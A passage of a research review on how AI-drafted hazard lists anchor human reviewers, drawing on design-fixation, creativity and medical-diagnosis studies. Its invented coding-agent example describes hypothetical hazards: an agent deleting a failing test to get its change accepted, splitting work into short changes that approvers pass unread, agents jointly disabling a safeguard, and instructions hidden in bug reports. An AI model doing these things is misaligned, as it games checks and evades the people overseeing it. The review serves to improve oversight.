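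*A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025) describes a later OpenAI code reviewer, an AI that can search a whole project and run its code, unlike CriticGPT, which saw only short pieces. By late 2025 it reviewed every proposed code change inside OpenAI. Programmers changed their code in response to 52.7% of its comments, and fewer changes needed bug fixes later.

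The designers accepted that this reviewer would miss slightly more bugs in return for fewer false alarms, because programmers tend to ignore a tool that wastes their time. This tradeoff makes sense for everyday programming but is less suitable for a first list of hazards, where an uncertain entry may be worth a few minutes of someone's time. It also makes a lack of comments weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Trębacz and colleagues warn that teams could start to treat a clean review as a guarantee, a form of automation bias.

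### Better lists that look alike

All these results concern one person or one team. When several people use the same AI, each person's work can improve while the group produces a narrower range of ideas. Doshi and Hauser (2024), in *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, gave some writers story ideas from a language model and let others write without them. Readers found the AI-aided stories more creative, better written and more enjoyable, and the less creative writers gained most. But the AI-aided stories were also more similar to one another.

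The same thing could happen to lists of hazards. Suppose two teams work without a draft and each finds 12 hazards, 3 of which are on both lists, for a combined total of 21. Now suppose both teams start with the same AI draft of 10 hazards, and each keeps all 10 and adds 5. If they have one addition in common, the combined total is 19. Each team's list has grown from 12 to 15, so each could reasonably say the draft helped, but the combined list is shorter by two.

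*ChatGPT Decreases Idea Diversity in Brainstorming* (Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch, 2025) reports such overlap in a reanalysis of earlier experiments by Lee and Chung. Each participant in those experiments had submitted one idea, with or without ChatGPT's help, and the ideas from ChatGPT users had received better ratings. In one task, people had to invent a toy using a brick and a fan. Among ChatGPT users, 94% of the ideas shared concepts with other ideas (Mack Institute, *New in Nature*), whereas all the ideas from the group without AI were unique (Penn Today). Nine ChatGPT users gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle" (Axios, *Study*, 2025).

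These experiments used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and a newer model might give more varied answers. Asking each person for a single idea also makes the overlap look worse than it would be for a threat model. If a model suggests one toy most often, many people will submit it, but if they each had to list 20 toys, they would include others too. Even so, the result shows that a group may gain little variety by asking the same model the same question many times.

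In an experiment with more than 800 participants from over 40 countries, people looked at example ideas and then wrote their own. Seeing many ideas from ChatGPT made the group's ideas more varied but didn't change individual creativity. AI help therefore doesn't always make people's ideas more alike. The effect may depend on whether people adopt the AI's idea or try to depart from it.

Reviews of the research don't settle the matter. *Artificial Intelligence and Employee Innovation* concludes that AI can raise weaker performers' work while making everyone's work more similar. *Creativity beyond the isolated mind* reaches much the same view, but both rely heavily on the story-writing result, so they add little independent support. The second also cites a meta-analysis of work by people and AI together, in which outcomes varied substantially and the benefit depended on what each was good at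 and how their contributions were combined. This fits the evidence on hazards fairly well, since CriticGPT helped most where it was better than the contractors, and Govers and colleagues' teams got more from the AI on the subject they understood better.

There is less direct evidence that AI makes reviewers' findings alike. The best comes from Tufano and colleagues' experiment, where reviews that started from a GPT-4 review covered fewer different lines of code as a group. Govers and colleagues asked raters whether each risk was "unique", meaning specific to the chatbot or kidney system. Scores were similar with and without AI, which they take as a sign of diverse ideas. But three teams could list the same highly specific risk and all score well, so this measure can't show whether the teams' lists overlapped.

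Similarity also matters less for hazards than for stories or toys, because ten reviewers who all list the same serious hazard may simply be right. A shared draft does harm when it leads reviewers to miss hazards that some of them would otherwise have found. An organisation with only one reviewer has no variety between reviewers to lose, but one that pays for several independent reviews loses part of their value if they all start from the same draft.

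### How much do separate teams differ?

The more two teams' lists would have differed without the draft, the more variety a shared draft can remove. If the teams would have found nearly the same hazards anyway, it can't make their lists much more alike.

Hospitals provide some of the few cases in which two teams have analysed the same process. In *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs*, Shebl and colleagues compared two teams that used FMEA to look for failures in how a hospital gives patients two antibiotics, vancomycin and gentamicin. Both teams identified the same main steps (prescribing, administering and monitoring), which matched what a researcher had observed on the ward. The teams divided the steps more finely than the researcher had, to make the failures easier to list.

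That agreement is reassuring about the map of the process but is little evidence about the hazards. Two teams can agree that a nurse administers the drug and then imagine quite different mistakes at that step. If an AI's draft supplied both the map and the failures, the teams would lose a chance to differ on the failures, where differences are most useful. Both teams could also miss a hazard that lies outside the steps listed on a shared map.

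Two teams don't necessarily search for hazards independently. In *Application of failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to improve medication safety*, 13 pharmacists at a Sri Lankan teaching hospital analysed how the hospital dispenses medicines. They split into two teams to avoid disrupting their daily work. The teams had a similar mix of seniority and followed the same steps, and the same researcher led all their discussions. A shared leader can carry ideas from one team to the other, much as a shared draft would.

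Experts can differ widely even when they judge the same written hazard. Wang and colleagues had three researchers rate each harm from the Farsight experiment, and agreement was only slightly better than chance. The average kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.14 for likelihood and 0.09 for severity. For example, one participant suggested that a wrong summary could damage a journalist's reputation, and the researchers rated the likelihood 1, 4 and 3 on a scale from 1 to 4. Such differences make it harder for a team to agree on one rating, but they also mean that a hazard one reviewer dismisses may be kept because another takes it seriously. If all three had first seen an AI rate the harm "unlikely", anchoring could have made them less likely to take it seriously.

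Sometimes two teams study the same process because their experience differs. In *Risk assessment of failure during transitioning from in-centre to home haemodialysis*, hospitals in London and Singapore studied what could go wrong when kidney patients start cleaning their blood with a machine at home instead of in a clinic. One hospital had decades of experience with home treatment and the other was still planning its programme. The teams did their analyses independently and then adjusted them together. An experienced team knows about failures that a newcomer wouldn't expect, but it may take for granted a step that a newcomer would question. If both teams read the same AI draft first, they could still contribute, but they would be more likely to start with the same questions.

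## Which warnings, instructions and kinds of draft reduce fixation?

When overseers read an AI's draft first, changing the draft or its instructions might reduce fixation. In some experiments, designers copied less from an example when researchers told them exactly which faults to avoid or gave them other material to work with. Unusual examples also lead to more original ideas than ordinary ones. General warnings have had mixed results, and remedies designed for AI output have been tested on very few people or none. Almost all of these studies counted copied features or original ideas, so they don't show whether any remedy helps people find the hazards a draft omits.

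An invented example illustrates each remedy. A company lets an AI agent edit its code, run tests and propose changes for a programmer to approve. An AI drafts a threat model with four entries: an attacker could hide instructions in a bug report, add a malicious package to the project, steal the agent's login, or trick the agent into printing a password. The draft omits three hazards. The agent could delete a failing test to get its change accepted, programmers could approve changes without reading them, and two agents could make changes that look harmless separately but together switch off a safeguard.

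### Warnings and instructions

The easiest remedy is to tell people not to follow the example. Jansson and Smith's students drew straws and mouthpieces even though the instructions forbade both, but such an instruction worked better in Chrysikou and Weisberg's *Following the wrong footsteps* (2005). In their first experiment, 89 undergraduates thought aloud while they designed. One group saw no example, another saw a faulty example with a description of its faults, and a third saw the faulty example with an instruction to avoid those faults.

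People given only the description still showed clear fixation, while people given the instruction did not. Chrysikou and Weisberg used five measures: overall likeness, copied parts, similar principles, the faults they had pointed out, and other faults. Thinking aloud might have made people more careful, but the instruction also reduced fixation in a second experiment with 60 people who worked silently.

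Other instructions have had mixed results. Luchins found that the instruction "don't be blind" reduced the fixation effect in the water-jar puzzle by about 55%. *The effect of explicit instructions in idea generation studies*, by Vasconcelos, Neroni and Crilly, describes two further experiments. In a 2010 experiment by Yilmaz and colleagues, an instruction not to reproduce the examples reduced copying, but in a 2007 experiment by Perttula and Sipilä, people copied despite such an instruction. In the 1993 experiments with toys and creatures, people told to differ from the examples copied them as much as people who were not told to.

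Vasconcelos and colleagues then tested the wording of instructions on 303 students. In the first part of the experiment, 168 engineering students worked on the problem of outgrown bicycles in six groups of 28. One group saw no example, and the other five saw a modular bicycle. One of those five received no instruction about using the example's features. The other four received instructions that ranged from "make sure you do not use features from this example" to "make sure you use" them.

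Vasconcelos and colleagues found that encouraging students to copy features of an example bicycle greatly increased copying, but discouraging them made no difference, however strict the instruction was. This is weaker evidence against warnings than it seems. Students who saw the bicycle but got no instruction used about as many of its features as students who never saw it, so there was little copying for a warning to prevent.

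They also found that seeing an example changed how many ideas students had and what kinds, and that none of the instructions altered this effect. This result is more worrying for overseers, because it suggests that instructions about copying may do nothing to widen a search.

How specific the examples are may also matter. *Specificity and Abstraction of Examples* notes that most experiments in which people fixated despite instructions used very specific examples. It also reports that when people had to diverge from the examples, specific and abstract ones had opposite effects on fixation. Abstract examples probably reduce it, since most of the failures involved specific ones.

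A general warning on the coding agent's draft could read, "This list may be incomplete, so do not limit yourself to it." A more useful warning would name the pattern in the draft, for example, "Every entry starts with an outside attacker, so look for hazards that start with the agent or with staff." This gives reviewers something definite to do, as Chrysikou and Weisberg's instruction did. But they knew which faults to name because they had chosen the faulty examples. To write such a specific warning about a real draft, someone must already have noticed much of what is wrong with it.

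Everyone in the 1978 fault-tree experiment read a general warning, so the results can't show whether it helped a little, but it was clearly not enough to prevent fixation.

### Restating the problem and listing other categories

More material may work better than a warning. *A Study of Design Fixation, Its Mitigation and Perception in Engineering Design* (Linsey, Tseng and colleagues, 2010) tested this on 31 people at a design research workshop, who should have known about fixation. Most taught engineering at universities. The participants had 45 minutes to invent devices that shell peanuts quickly in places without electricity, with a prize for the most solutions.

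Nine people had only the brief. Another twelve also saw a petrol-powered press that crushes the shells but doesn't separate them from the nuts. The remaining ten saw the press and four aids: a short description of what the device must do, some analogies, a list of available energy sources and the result of a rough calculation.

People who saw only the press had fewer ideas than people with just the brief, and they used more of the press's features. People who also had the four aids used fewer of those features, relied less on petrol engines and had somewhat more ideas, though still fewer than people who never saw the press.

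Linsey and colleagues conclude that the aids are effective, but their data don't fully support this. The differences between people with and without the aids in copied features, use of petrol engines and variety of energy sources had p-values of 0.08 to 0.09. If the aids had no effect, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in twelve. The difference in the number of ideas was not statistically significant either.

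Everyone in the aided group received all four aids, so the experiment can't show which of them helped. The list of energy sources may have helped simply because people could copy from it. On average, the aided group used more energy sources than even the people who hadn't seen the press. Copying from a list may be a flaw in a study of creativity, but it doesn't matter when the aim is to find hazards.

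Participants who saw only the press tended to think it had helped them, or weren't sure, although they had fewer ideas than the group without it. If design researchers can't tell when an example is limiting their ideas, asking overseers whether a draft helped them is unlikely to reveal that it narrowed their search.

For the coding agent, a bare list of categories might consist of outside attackers, the agent's own behaviour, the people who approve its work, other agents, and monitoring, with no entries under these headings. A reviewer who worked through it would have a fair chance of finding the deleted test and the unread approvals. The two changes that do harm only in combination would be harder to find, because they could fall under several headings or none. The fault-tree results suggest that many reviewers would also overlook any category missing from the list.

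To restate the problem, the reviewer would write down what has to stay true for the agent to be safe, such as "somebody understands every change before it goes live", and then ask how that could fail. This starts from the company's needs rather than the attackers in the draft, so it may lead to different hazards.

### Building and testing

Engineers can also build and test a rough physical model, which may show them that a copied feature doesn't work. In a 2011 experiment, Youmans had people rebuild the example from a construction set to get used to the parts. Neroni, Vasconcelos and Crilly (2017), in *Studying Design Fixation with a Computer-Based Task*, cite Youmans's work as evidence that designers can reduce fixation. But building a model doesn't eliminate fixation. Vasconcelos and colleagues list the same experiment among those in which people repeated an example's features, even flawed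 ones.

Neroni and colleagues' own results are a reason not to expect too much from testing. The 36 engineers in their bridge-building game could test each design with a virtual train as often as they liked, with no time limit. Half began with five rounds that required every anchor point. The other half began with a round in which using every anchor point would exceed the budget, then played the remaining rounds in a mixed order.

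In four of the ten rounds, using every anchor point worked but cost more than necessary. Of the 18 people who had started with the five similar rounds, 15 (83%) built the more expensive kind of bridge in these four rounds, compared with 8 of the 18 (44%) in the mixed-order group. Neroni and colleagues found that both groups tested about the same number of designs per round, a little over two. A bridge passes the test if it holds the train, so passing does not show whether a cheaper bridge exists.

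A team reviewing the coding agent could similarly act out each entry in a sandbox, for example by planting instructions in a bug report, to see whether the listed attacks work. The team might happen to see the agent delete a test, but if all four attacks failed, the draft could also look better than it is.

### Examples from outside the usual category

The mixed order in the bridge game seems to have helped because people met a case early that broke the usual pattern. An unusual example in a draft might help in the same way. *The impacts of examples on creative design* (Agogué, Kazakçi and colleagues, 2014) reports two studies comparing restrictive examples with expansive ones. The task, which needs very little engineering knowledge, was to drop a hen's egg from 10 metres without breaking it. Wrapping the egg in padding would count as restrictive, because it leaves the egg as it is, while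 freezing it first would probably count as expansive.

People who saw a restrictive example proposed less original solutions than people who saw an expansive one. This agrees with Sio and colleagues' meta-analysis, which also found better results with unusual examples. But greater originality doesn't show that people searched more widely, since a group could have very original ideas about changing the egg and none about the ground it lands on.

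In the draft about the coding agent, a fifth attack through another kind of file would be restrictive. An expansive entry might be that the agent learns which programmer approves short changes unread and splits its work into short changes. This entry treats the programmer as part of the hazard, while the others treat the programmer as a safeguard. A reviewer who reads it may start to question other safeguards. But somebody has to think of the unusual entry first, and an AI that lists four outside attackers may not produce it without being asked. The reviewer could also focus so much on office habits that they never consider the two conflicting agents.

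### AI output that takes more effort to use

Another approach is to show people less of the example, so they have to supply the rest. *Drag or Traction* (Kocaballi, Kizana and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2014 experiment by Cheng and colleagues in which partial photographs of products reduced fixation. The researchers whose 2024 experiment found more copying with Midjourney suggested that image generators could produce blurred or partly completed pictures, but the experiment did not test this.

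Kocaballi and colleagues tried something similar with text. Six designers, three students and three professionals, used a tool built on GPT-4o to invent products that would help students. They had seven minutes for each of four tasks. The tool first showed its ideas normally, then with every second word hidden, then one word at a time, and finally as cryptic metaphors.

| How the AI's ideas appeared | Ideas from all six designers | Ideas without the most productive designer |
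|---|---|---|
| Complete | 34 | 25 |
| Every second word hidden | 23 | 16 |
| One word at a time | 33 | 22 |
| Cryptic metaphor | 32 | 18 |

Judging by the totals, slow and cryptic output seems to barely reduce the number of ideas, but one designer produced 14 of the 32 ideas in the last task. The other five had fewer ideas in every altered version than in the normal one. Everyone also did the tasks in the same order, so tiredness or practice could explain some of the differences, as Kocaballi and colleagues acknowledge. The study did not measure fixation or variety.

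Designers picked keywords out of the broken text and treated the metaphors as puzzles. Some used the slow display to think of their own ideas, which is similar to withholding a draft until reviewers have done their own work. Two designers disliked all of the altered displays, including the one who most needed them, who had copied the AI's ideas word for word when they appeared normally. Kocaballi and colleagues propose explaining the purpose of the altered displays to users and letting them switch the displays off, but they tested neither idea. An off switch would be easy to abuse if the people who rely most on the AI are the first to use it.

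Hiding every second word would be a bad idea in a safety document, because a reviewer has to check each entry's exact claim. Marking the draft's gaps seems more practical. The coding agent's draft could keep its four complete entries and add two headings, "Hazards from the approval process" and "Hazards from several agents working together", each followed by "not analysed". This would prompt the reviewer to fill the gaps and make clear that they are not findings that no hazard exists. But the AI can mark only the gaps it has identified, so if it missed the possibility that the agent might delete a test, the draft would not mark that gap.

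Tools can also make people reflect by requiring more work from them before the AI responds. In *Reviving Reflection-in-Action* (Wadinambiarachchi, Waycott and Wadley, 2026), nine design students invented mascots for apps. Each student used an image generator in three ways, for 20 minutes each and in varying order: typing a description, drawing a sketch, and drawing a sketch with a few descriptive tags. In both sketching versions, a hidden prompt also kept the AI's pictures rough.

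The students then drew their own mascots on paper, producing 55 after typing, 68 after sketching and 54 after sketching with tags. Wadinambiarachchi and colleagues estimated a 74% probability that sketching increased the number, which is weak evidence. They found no clear effect on variety, and originality was slightly lower with tags than with typing. The students preferred typing. Because nobody worked without AI and the researchers did not count copied features, the experiment can't show whether any version reduced fixation.

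### Assistants that ask what is missing

Tetteh and colleagues wrote 21 rules for their STPA hazard-analysis assistant, several of which deal with omissions. The assistant must call its analysis a starting point and list the areas it has not covered and the types of hazard it may have missed, such as organisational ones. After each section, it must ask the engineer whether there are items to add, remove or explain further. The suggested wording in another rule is "I may have missed hazards related to", followed by specific areas.

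The rules change what the AI writes. Tetteh and colleagues tested them with 20 requests designed to provoke bad behaviour, such as inventing a citation or skipping a type of failure. The average safety score rose from 1.03 to 1.85 out of 2 with the rules, while a general instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest had almost no effect (1.05). But the trial scored only the AI's text, and no engineer answered the questions, so it doesn't show whether the questions help anyone find a hazard. An engineer who sees "items to add?" after every section may also soon start clicking past it.

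The wording of the question probably makes a large difference. "Have I missed anything?" doesn't help the coding agent's reviewer decide where to look. "How could the agent get a bad change accepted?" points towards the deleted test and the unread approvals without describing either, much like the short hints in Govers and colleagues' workshops. "What could two agents do together that neither could do alone?" does the same for the conflicting changes. A company could reuse these general questions on every draft, so the AI would not have to know which hazards a particular draft had left out.

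Questions alone may not be enough for reviewers who don't know what a good answer looks like. In the Farsight experiment, people who used a written guide to thinking about harms found no more harms afterwards, while people who saw AI-written harms did.

### Ranking the remedies

The ranking below reflects how well researchers have shown that each remedy reduces copying or leads to more original ideas.

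| Rank | Remedy | Evidence from people | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A few unusual examples | A meta-analysis of 43 studies; two studies by Agogué and colleagues | Original ideas can still cover a narrow range |
| 2 | An instruction to avoid named faults | Two successful experiments with 149 people in total; one earlier failure | Somebody must already know the faults |
| 3 | A restated problem with a list of categories | One experiment with 31 people | Results just short of statistical significance |
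| 4 | Partial examples, or building and testing | Some success in product design | A successful test doesn't reveal what is missing |
| 5 | A general warning | Successes and failures | It gives no direction to the search |
| 6 | Fragmented, slow, cryptic or rough AI output | Two studies with 15 people in total | Neither measured fixation |
| 7 | Questions from the AI about what is missing | None | Engineers may ignore them |

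The list of categories seems more useful for finding omitted hazards than its third place suggests, because a company can write one without knowing what a particular draft has missed and can use the same list for every coding agent it reviews. The instruction to avoid named faults has stronger evidence, but it would be most useful to a company that had already found the gaps.

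## Should reviewers work before, alongside or after the AI?

Reviewers who write down their own ideas before seeing an AI's are less likely to repeat the AI's answers, but their answers aren't reliably better. When the task was to list many ideas, people tended to produce more if they worked alone first or got help only once they were stuck. When doctors had to reach a diagnosis, seeing the AI's opinion first worked at least as well as seeing it second. Both results can be right, because following a good AI improves a single answer but can't help reviewers find a hazard that its draft omits.

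Besides "draft first" and "own list first", an overseer can choose two other orders of work. With "help on request", the AI contributes only when the reviewer asks. With "separate lists", neither the reviewer nor the AI sees the other's work until someone merges the lists. The experiments below compare some of these orders, but none compares all four or asks people to find hazards.

### Examples shown early, late or when people are stuck

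Kulkarni, Dow and Klemmer (2012), in *Early and Repeated Exposure to Examples Improves Creative Work*, asked 81 people to draw creatures for an Earth-like planet, much as in Smith's 1993 experiments. Everyone drew in two seven-minute sessions. Before each session, they spent 90 seconds either thinking about what to draw or looking at three example creatures that had the same features in common as Smith's examples. Participants were told not to copy.

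| When people saw the examples | Drawings per session | Copied features per drawing | Uncommon features per drawing | Creativity rating, out of 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 4.00 | 0.39 | 0.95 | 3.71 |
| Before the first session | 3.00 | 0.57 | 1.15 | 4.10 |
| Before the second session | 3.68 | 0.52 | 0.78 | 3.43 |
| Before both sessions | 3.00 | 0.64 | 1.21 | 4.22 |

The people who saw examples only before the second session worked in something like the own-list-first order. Seeing examples late increased copying and didn't improve creativity, although the researchers had expected this group to copy less and be just as creative. The group's average in the table understates how much they copied after seeing examples, because it includes drawings they made before. If those early drawings had as few copied features as the drawings by people who never saw examples, the later ones had about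 0.7 copied features each. Working alone first therefore doesn't seem to stop people from copying once they see an example.

People who saw examples at the start, however, made a quarter fewer drawings than people who never saw any. The late group made 4.10 drawings in the first session and 3.13 in the second, after seeing the examples. Kulkarni and colleagues suggest that examples raise people's standard for an acceptable drawing, so they spend longer on each one. If a polished draft affects reviewers in the same way, having them list hazards first would help by getting half-formed ones on paper before they see the draft.

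For an overseer, the drop in the number of drawings matters more than the higher creativity ratings. But the researchers didn't measure how many different kinds of creature each person drew, so the experiment can't show which timing gives the widest range.

Another option is to show reviewers the AI's draft once they run out of ideas. In *Providing Timely Examples Improves the Quantity and Quality of Generated Ideas*, Siangliulue, Chan and colleagues gave 97 people 15 minutes to invent products using a fabric that can display pictures and respond to touch. One group saw no examples. The other three groups saw examples three at a time. One saw them at the start and then every three minutes, another whenever they had stopped typing for 30 seconds, and the third whenever they pressed a button.

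| When three new examples appeared | Average number of ideas |
|---|---|
| Never | 10.9 |
| At the start and every three minutes | 8.8 |
| After 30 seconds without typing | 13.8 |
| On request | 10.9 |

The group that saw examples from the start most closely resembles reviewers who see the AI's draft first, and it produced 36% fewer ideas than the group that saw them after a pause. This was the only statistically significant difference between any two groups. According to the paper's summary, examples at regular intervals also led to fewer ideas than no examples, but the data are too uncertain to establish that.

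People who asked for examples had no more ideas than people who saw none, but outside raters judged their ideas more novel. The comparison is somewhat biased towards help on request, because the researchers excluded 7 of the 26 people in that group for asking once or never. An organisation couldn't exclude such people from its own results, since overseers who never ask for help would be a drawback of offering it only on request.

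A 30-second pause would also be a poor sign that a safety reviewer is stuck. Someone inventing products may well be stuck after half a minute, but a reviewer who has stopped typing may be reading a system diagram or working through an accident. An AI that interrupted then could break off a line of thought that would have led to a new hazard.

### Writers who used a language model early or late

Qin, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Timing Matters*, more directly compared starting with the AI's ideas and starting with one's own. They asked 60 people to think of points supporting a health claim, for example that urine makes a jellyfish sting worse. Half could use GPT-4 from the start, and the other half had to write three ideas of their own before opening the AI panel.

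| Average per person | AI from the start | Own ideas first |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas submitted | 3.9 | 5.6 |
| Similarity to the AI's ideas | 0.90 | 0.65 |
| Time taken | 9.6 minutes | 11.9 minutes |
| Sense of ownership, out of 7 | 4.0 | 5.0 |

The difference in similarity was statistically significant, but the difference in the number of ideas narrowly missed significance (p = 0.063). The number of ideas also varied widely among people who wrote their own ideas first, so a few prolific writers could have raised the average. The summary's statement that early use of the AI "reduced the number of original ideas" is therefore stronger than the evidence supports.

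The two groups didn't differ detectably in how varied each person's ideas were. If anything, people who used the AI from the start had slightly more varied ideas. So the other group's longer lists may have contained more points of a similar kind, and a longer list of hazards could have the same weakness.

The lower similarity follows partly from the rules, because people who had written three ideas before opening the AI panel could not have borrowed those three from it. This shows how writing one's own list first can help even if the later search is no better, but it doesn't show that people searched more widely once they could see the AI's ideas.

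Ideas that people write before the AI responds can still change afterwards. Maier, Schneider and Feuerriegel (2026), in *Partnering with Generative AI*, asked 486 people to find new uses for car parts such as cameras and sensors. In three of the five conditions, people wrote an idea on their own before GPT-4.1 responded, so comparing them tests who takes the lead afterwards, not the order. In the model-led condition, the AI rewrote the idea. In one human-led condition, it made suggestions. In the other, it offered alternatives from other fields and then asked questions, while the person did the rewriting.

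Ideas that the AI rewrote got the highest average quality score, 3.11, compared with 2.96 when the AI asked questions instead and 2.68 when people worked without AI. But rewriting made people's ideas more alike than they were at first, while questions made them less alike. In a sample of 20 conversations where the AI rewrote ideas, 90% of people accepted its version without developing it further. People who answered questions found the task much more demanding, rating it 60 out of 100, compared with 41 for people whose ideas the AI rewrote.

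In a second experiment, 640 people invented products for students, and those who answered questions again had more varied ideas than those whose ideas an AI rewrote once. The advantage disappeared when the AI rewrote in several steps and people chose between versions. In both experiments, people who chatted with GPT-4.1 had ideas at least as varied as people who answered questions, even though they didn't have to think of an idea first. Maier and colleagues suspect that some of the people who chatted ignored the limits of the task. Still, early access to an AI may not always make people's ideas more alike.

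The practical danger for an overseer is that an AI asked to "improve" a finished list may remove important detail. A reviewer might write that nobody watches the monitoring alerts during the night shift, and the AI might change this to "insufficient monitoring", which looks tidier but leaves out what is wrong. Keeping an unedited copy of the reviewer's list would prevent that loss.

### Reading X-rays and diagnosing patients

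Medical experiments mostly measure whether people reach the right answer. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists read 40 X-rays of dogs and marked which of 33 findings each image showed. Eleven saw the AI's answers together with the image. The other eight recorded their own answers first, then saw the AI's and could revise their answers.

| | AI shown with the image | AI shown after the reader's own answers |
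|---|---|---|
| Final answers that matched the AI's | 91% | 89% |
| Findings marked as present when the AI had flagged them | 71% | 65% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right* | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong* | 62% | 66% |
| Findings the AI had missed that readers found* | 73% | 75% |
| Findings wrongly flagged by the AI that readers accepted* | 41% | 36% |

*Only for findings on which radiologists rarely disagree.

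Readers who saw the AI's answers at once followed them more often than readers who answered first, whether the AI was right or wrong. Their overall accuracy was only slightly higher, at 91% compared with 90%. On the starred figures, seeing the AI's answers first is better if the AI is wrong less than about a third of the time, but the differences are too uncertain to rely on that threshold.

The figure for findings the AI had missed comes closest in these experiments to measuring omitted hazards, and order made almost no difference to it. Seeing the AI's output first mainly made readers accept more false alarms, with little sign that they overlooked more. But the study had so few readers that it could have failed to detect a real difference of 15 percentage points.

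The form probably helped too. It listed all 33 findings, so every reader had to answer yes or no to each one, including those the AI had missed. A reviewer with a blank page gets no such prompt, so the experiment is better evidence about judging listed hazards than about thinking of new ones. It also suggests that giving reviewers a list of categories might reduce the harm from reading a draft first.

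Order also mattered less for findings that needed immediate care. Readers who saw the AI first accepted 76% of its flags for less serious findings, compared with 65% for readers who answered first. For the urgent findings, the figures were 67% and 65%. Fogliato and colleagues suggest that people put more effort into the serious findings. They decided to make this comparison after the experiment, so it needs repeating before anyone relies on it for severe hazards.

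Readers who saw the AI's output immediately agreed with one another somewhat more than readers who answered first (kappa 0.55 versus 0.49). An organisation that wants several independent opinions therefore has a reason to have reviewers write their own lists before seeing the AI's, even if each reviewer would be about equally accurate either way.

Fogliato and colleagues review earlier experiments with lay people, which had similarly mixed results. In one, recording a prediction before seeing the AI's advice slightly improved accuracy. Another found no difference, and a third found that people relied less on wrong advice.

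Alberdi's mammogram readers looked at the films before seeing the software's marks but didn't record their answers, and they still missed more of the cancers the software hadn't marked. The veterinary radiologists had to record their answers and later changed almost none of them, so writing an answer down may be what protects it. Alberdi's experiment can't settle this because no group saw the films and the marks at the same time.

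The clearest result in favour of showing the AI's draft first comes from *From Tool to Teammate* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2025), a randomised trial in which 70 doctors had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 customised for the purpose. For each case, they gave three possible diagnoses with the evidence for and against each, a final diagnosis, and up to three next steps. One group saw the AI's analysis before answering. The other answered first, gave the AI the case and their answers, and then decided whether to revise them.

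Doctors who saw the AI first scored 85% on average, and those who saw it second scored 82%, a difference that was not statistically significant. The second group had scored 75% before seeing the AI. On the final diagnosis and next steps alone, doctors who saw the AI first scored 8.9 percentage points higher, a significant difference (p = 0.026).

The AI working alone averaged 87%, so doctors could raise their scores by following it more closely. This is a good reason to show reviewers the AI's draft first when the AI is usually right and the task has one best answer. It is a much weaker reason to do so for a threat model, where the reviewer adds most by finding what the AI missed. The form also asked for only three possible diagnoses, so it couldn't measure whether seeing the AI's answer first reduced the number doctors thought of.

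### Help on request

The evidence from software developers on when to show an AI's review is mostly about what they prefer. Aðalsteinsson, Magnússon and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance*, watched ten employees of WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, review two real code changes each. For one change, an AI gave them a summary and a list of possible problems before they began. For the other, it only answered their questions.

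Most preferred the upfront review, especially for large changes or unfamiliar code. Some preferred to ask questions when they already knew the code well or wanted to stay in control. This makes sense, because people who don't understand a system may not know what to ask. But it also means that seeing the AI's draft first appeals most to the reviewers who are least able to notice what it has left out.

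One developer worried about being "a bit colored" by the AI's suggestions and missing something else. The same person proposed making their own list first, by looking for problems alone and then asking the AI whether there were any more. The researchers had designed the on-request version partly because Tufano had found that developers focus on the places an AI's review points to. However, they didn't count the faults that developers found, so the experiment can't show whether the worry was justified. Linsey's experiment with design researchers showed that people's preferences are a poor substitute for such a count.

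Giving AI help only on request has somewhat better support elsewhere. Fogliato and colleagues cite experiments in which people relied less on an AI and performed better when they had to ask for its advice or wait for it, though they also took longer. In Govers's workshops, some people wanted to start with their own ideas without being told to. An organisation can't count on this, because a reviewer with a deadline can ask the AI for a complete list in the first minute, which amounts to seeing the draft first.

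### What own list first costs

The extra time seems modest in these short tasks. Qin's participants took 24% longer when they wrote their own ideas first. In the trial with doctors, cases took an average of 688 seconds when the doctor answered first and 631 when the AI did, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. Excluding six doctors who hadn't followed the instructions raised the doctor-first average to 723 seconds and made the difference significant. The radiologists took about 190 seconds per image in either order.

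A threat model for a frontier AI system could take days to write, so these percentages may be a poor guide to how much time reviewers would spend writing their own list first. That list doesn't have to be complete, though. Qin's participants wrote only three ideas before they could use the AI, which suggests that a short list might preserve some of the benefit while taking little time. No experiment here compared short and long first lists.

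A more serious drawback is that people may ignore good advice once they have made up their minds. The radiologists who answered first changed only 70 of their 10,560 answers after seeing the AI's answers, or about 5% of those on which they and the AI disagreed. In 47 of the 70 changes, they added a finding that the AI had flagged. They found the AI useful for only 17% of the images, compared with 36% for those who saw its answers from the start.

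Some of this resistance was reasonable, because only about half of the findings the AI flagged were present. But the AI was more accurate overall than the readers, so they probably rejected some good advice. They may have been attached to their own answers. They may also have wanted to avoid the effort of reopening a finished X-ray, and Fogliato and colleagues found that readers often spent little time on the AI's answers.

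Readers who answered first were also less inclined to doubt themselves. When they saw a finding that needed immediate care and the AI hadn't flagged it, they wanted a colleague's opinion 9% of the time, compared with 22% for readers who saw the AI's output from the start, though these figures are uncertain. Such confidence helps an overseer keep a hazard that the AI doesn't mention, but it could also lead the overseer to dismiss a real hazard that only the AI found.

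The doctors were much more willing than the radiologists to change their answers. After they saw the AI's analysis, their scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. Their AI explained its reasoning, compared its diagnoses with theirs and criticised both, and the doctors had to state whether they would revise each answer. The radiologists saw only a percentage and a red triangle. The tasks differed in too many other ways to be sure, but the contrast suggests that people are less likely to ignore late advice if they have to respond to it.

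Having reviewers write their own list first has another drawback if they show it to the AI, because the AI may repeat it. The customised GPT-4 had instructions to analyse each case independently before considering the doctor's answers, and Everett and colleagues checked 58 cases to see whether it did. Its diagnoses included all three of the doctor's own in 48% of cases when it had seen the doctor's answers, compared with 3% when it hadn't.

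The AI's advice was less independent for doctors who answered first, which may partly explain why they did slightly worse. Because changing the order also changed the advice, the trial doesn't cleanly test the effect of order.

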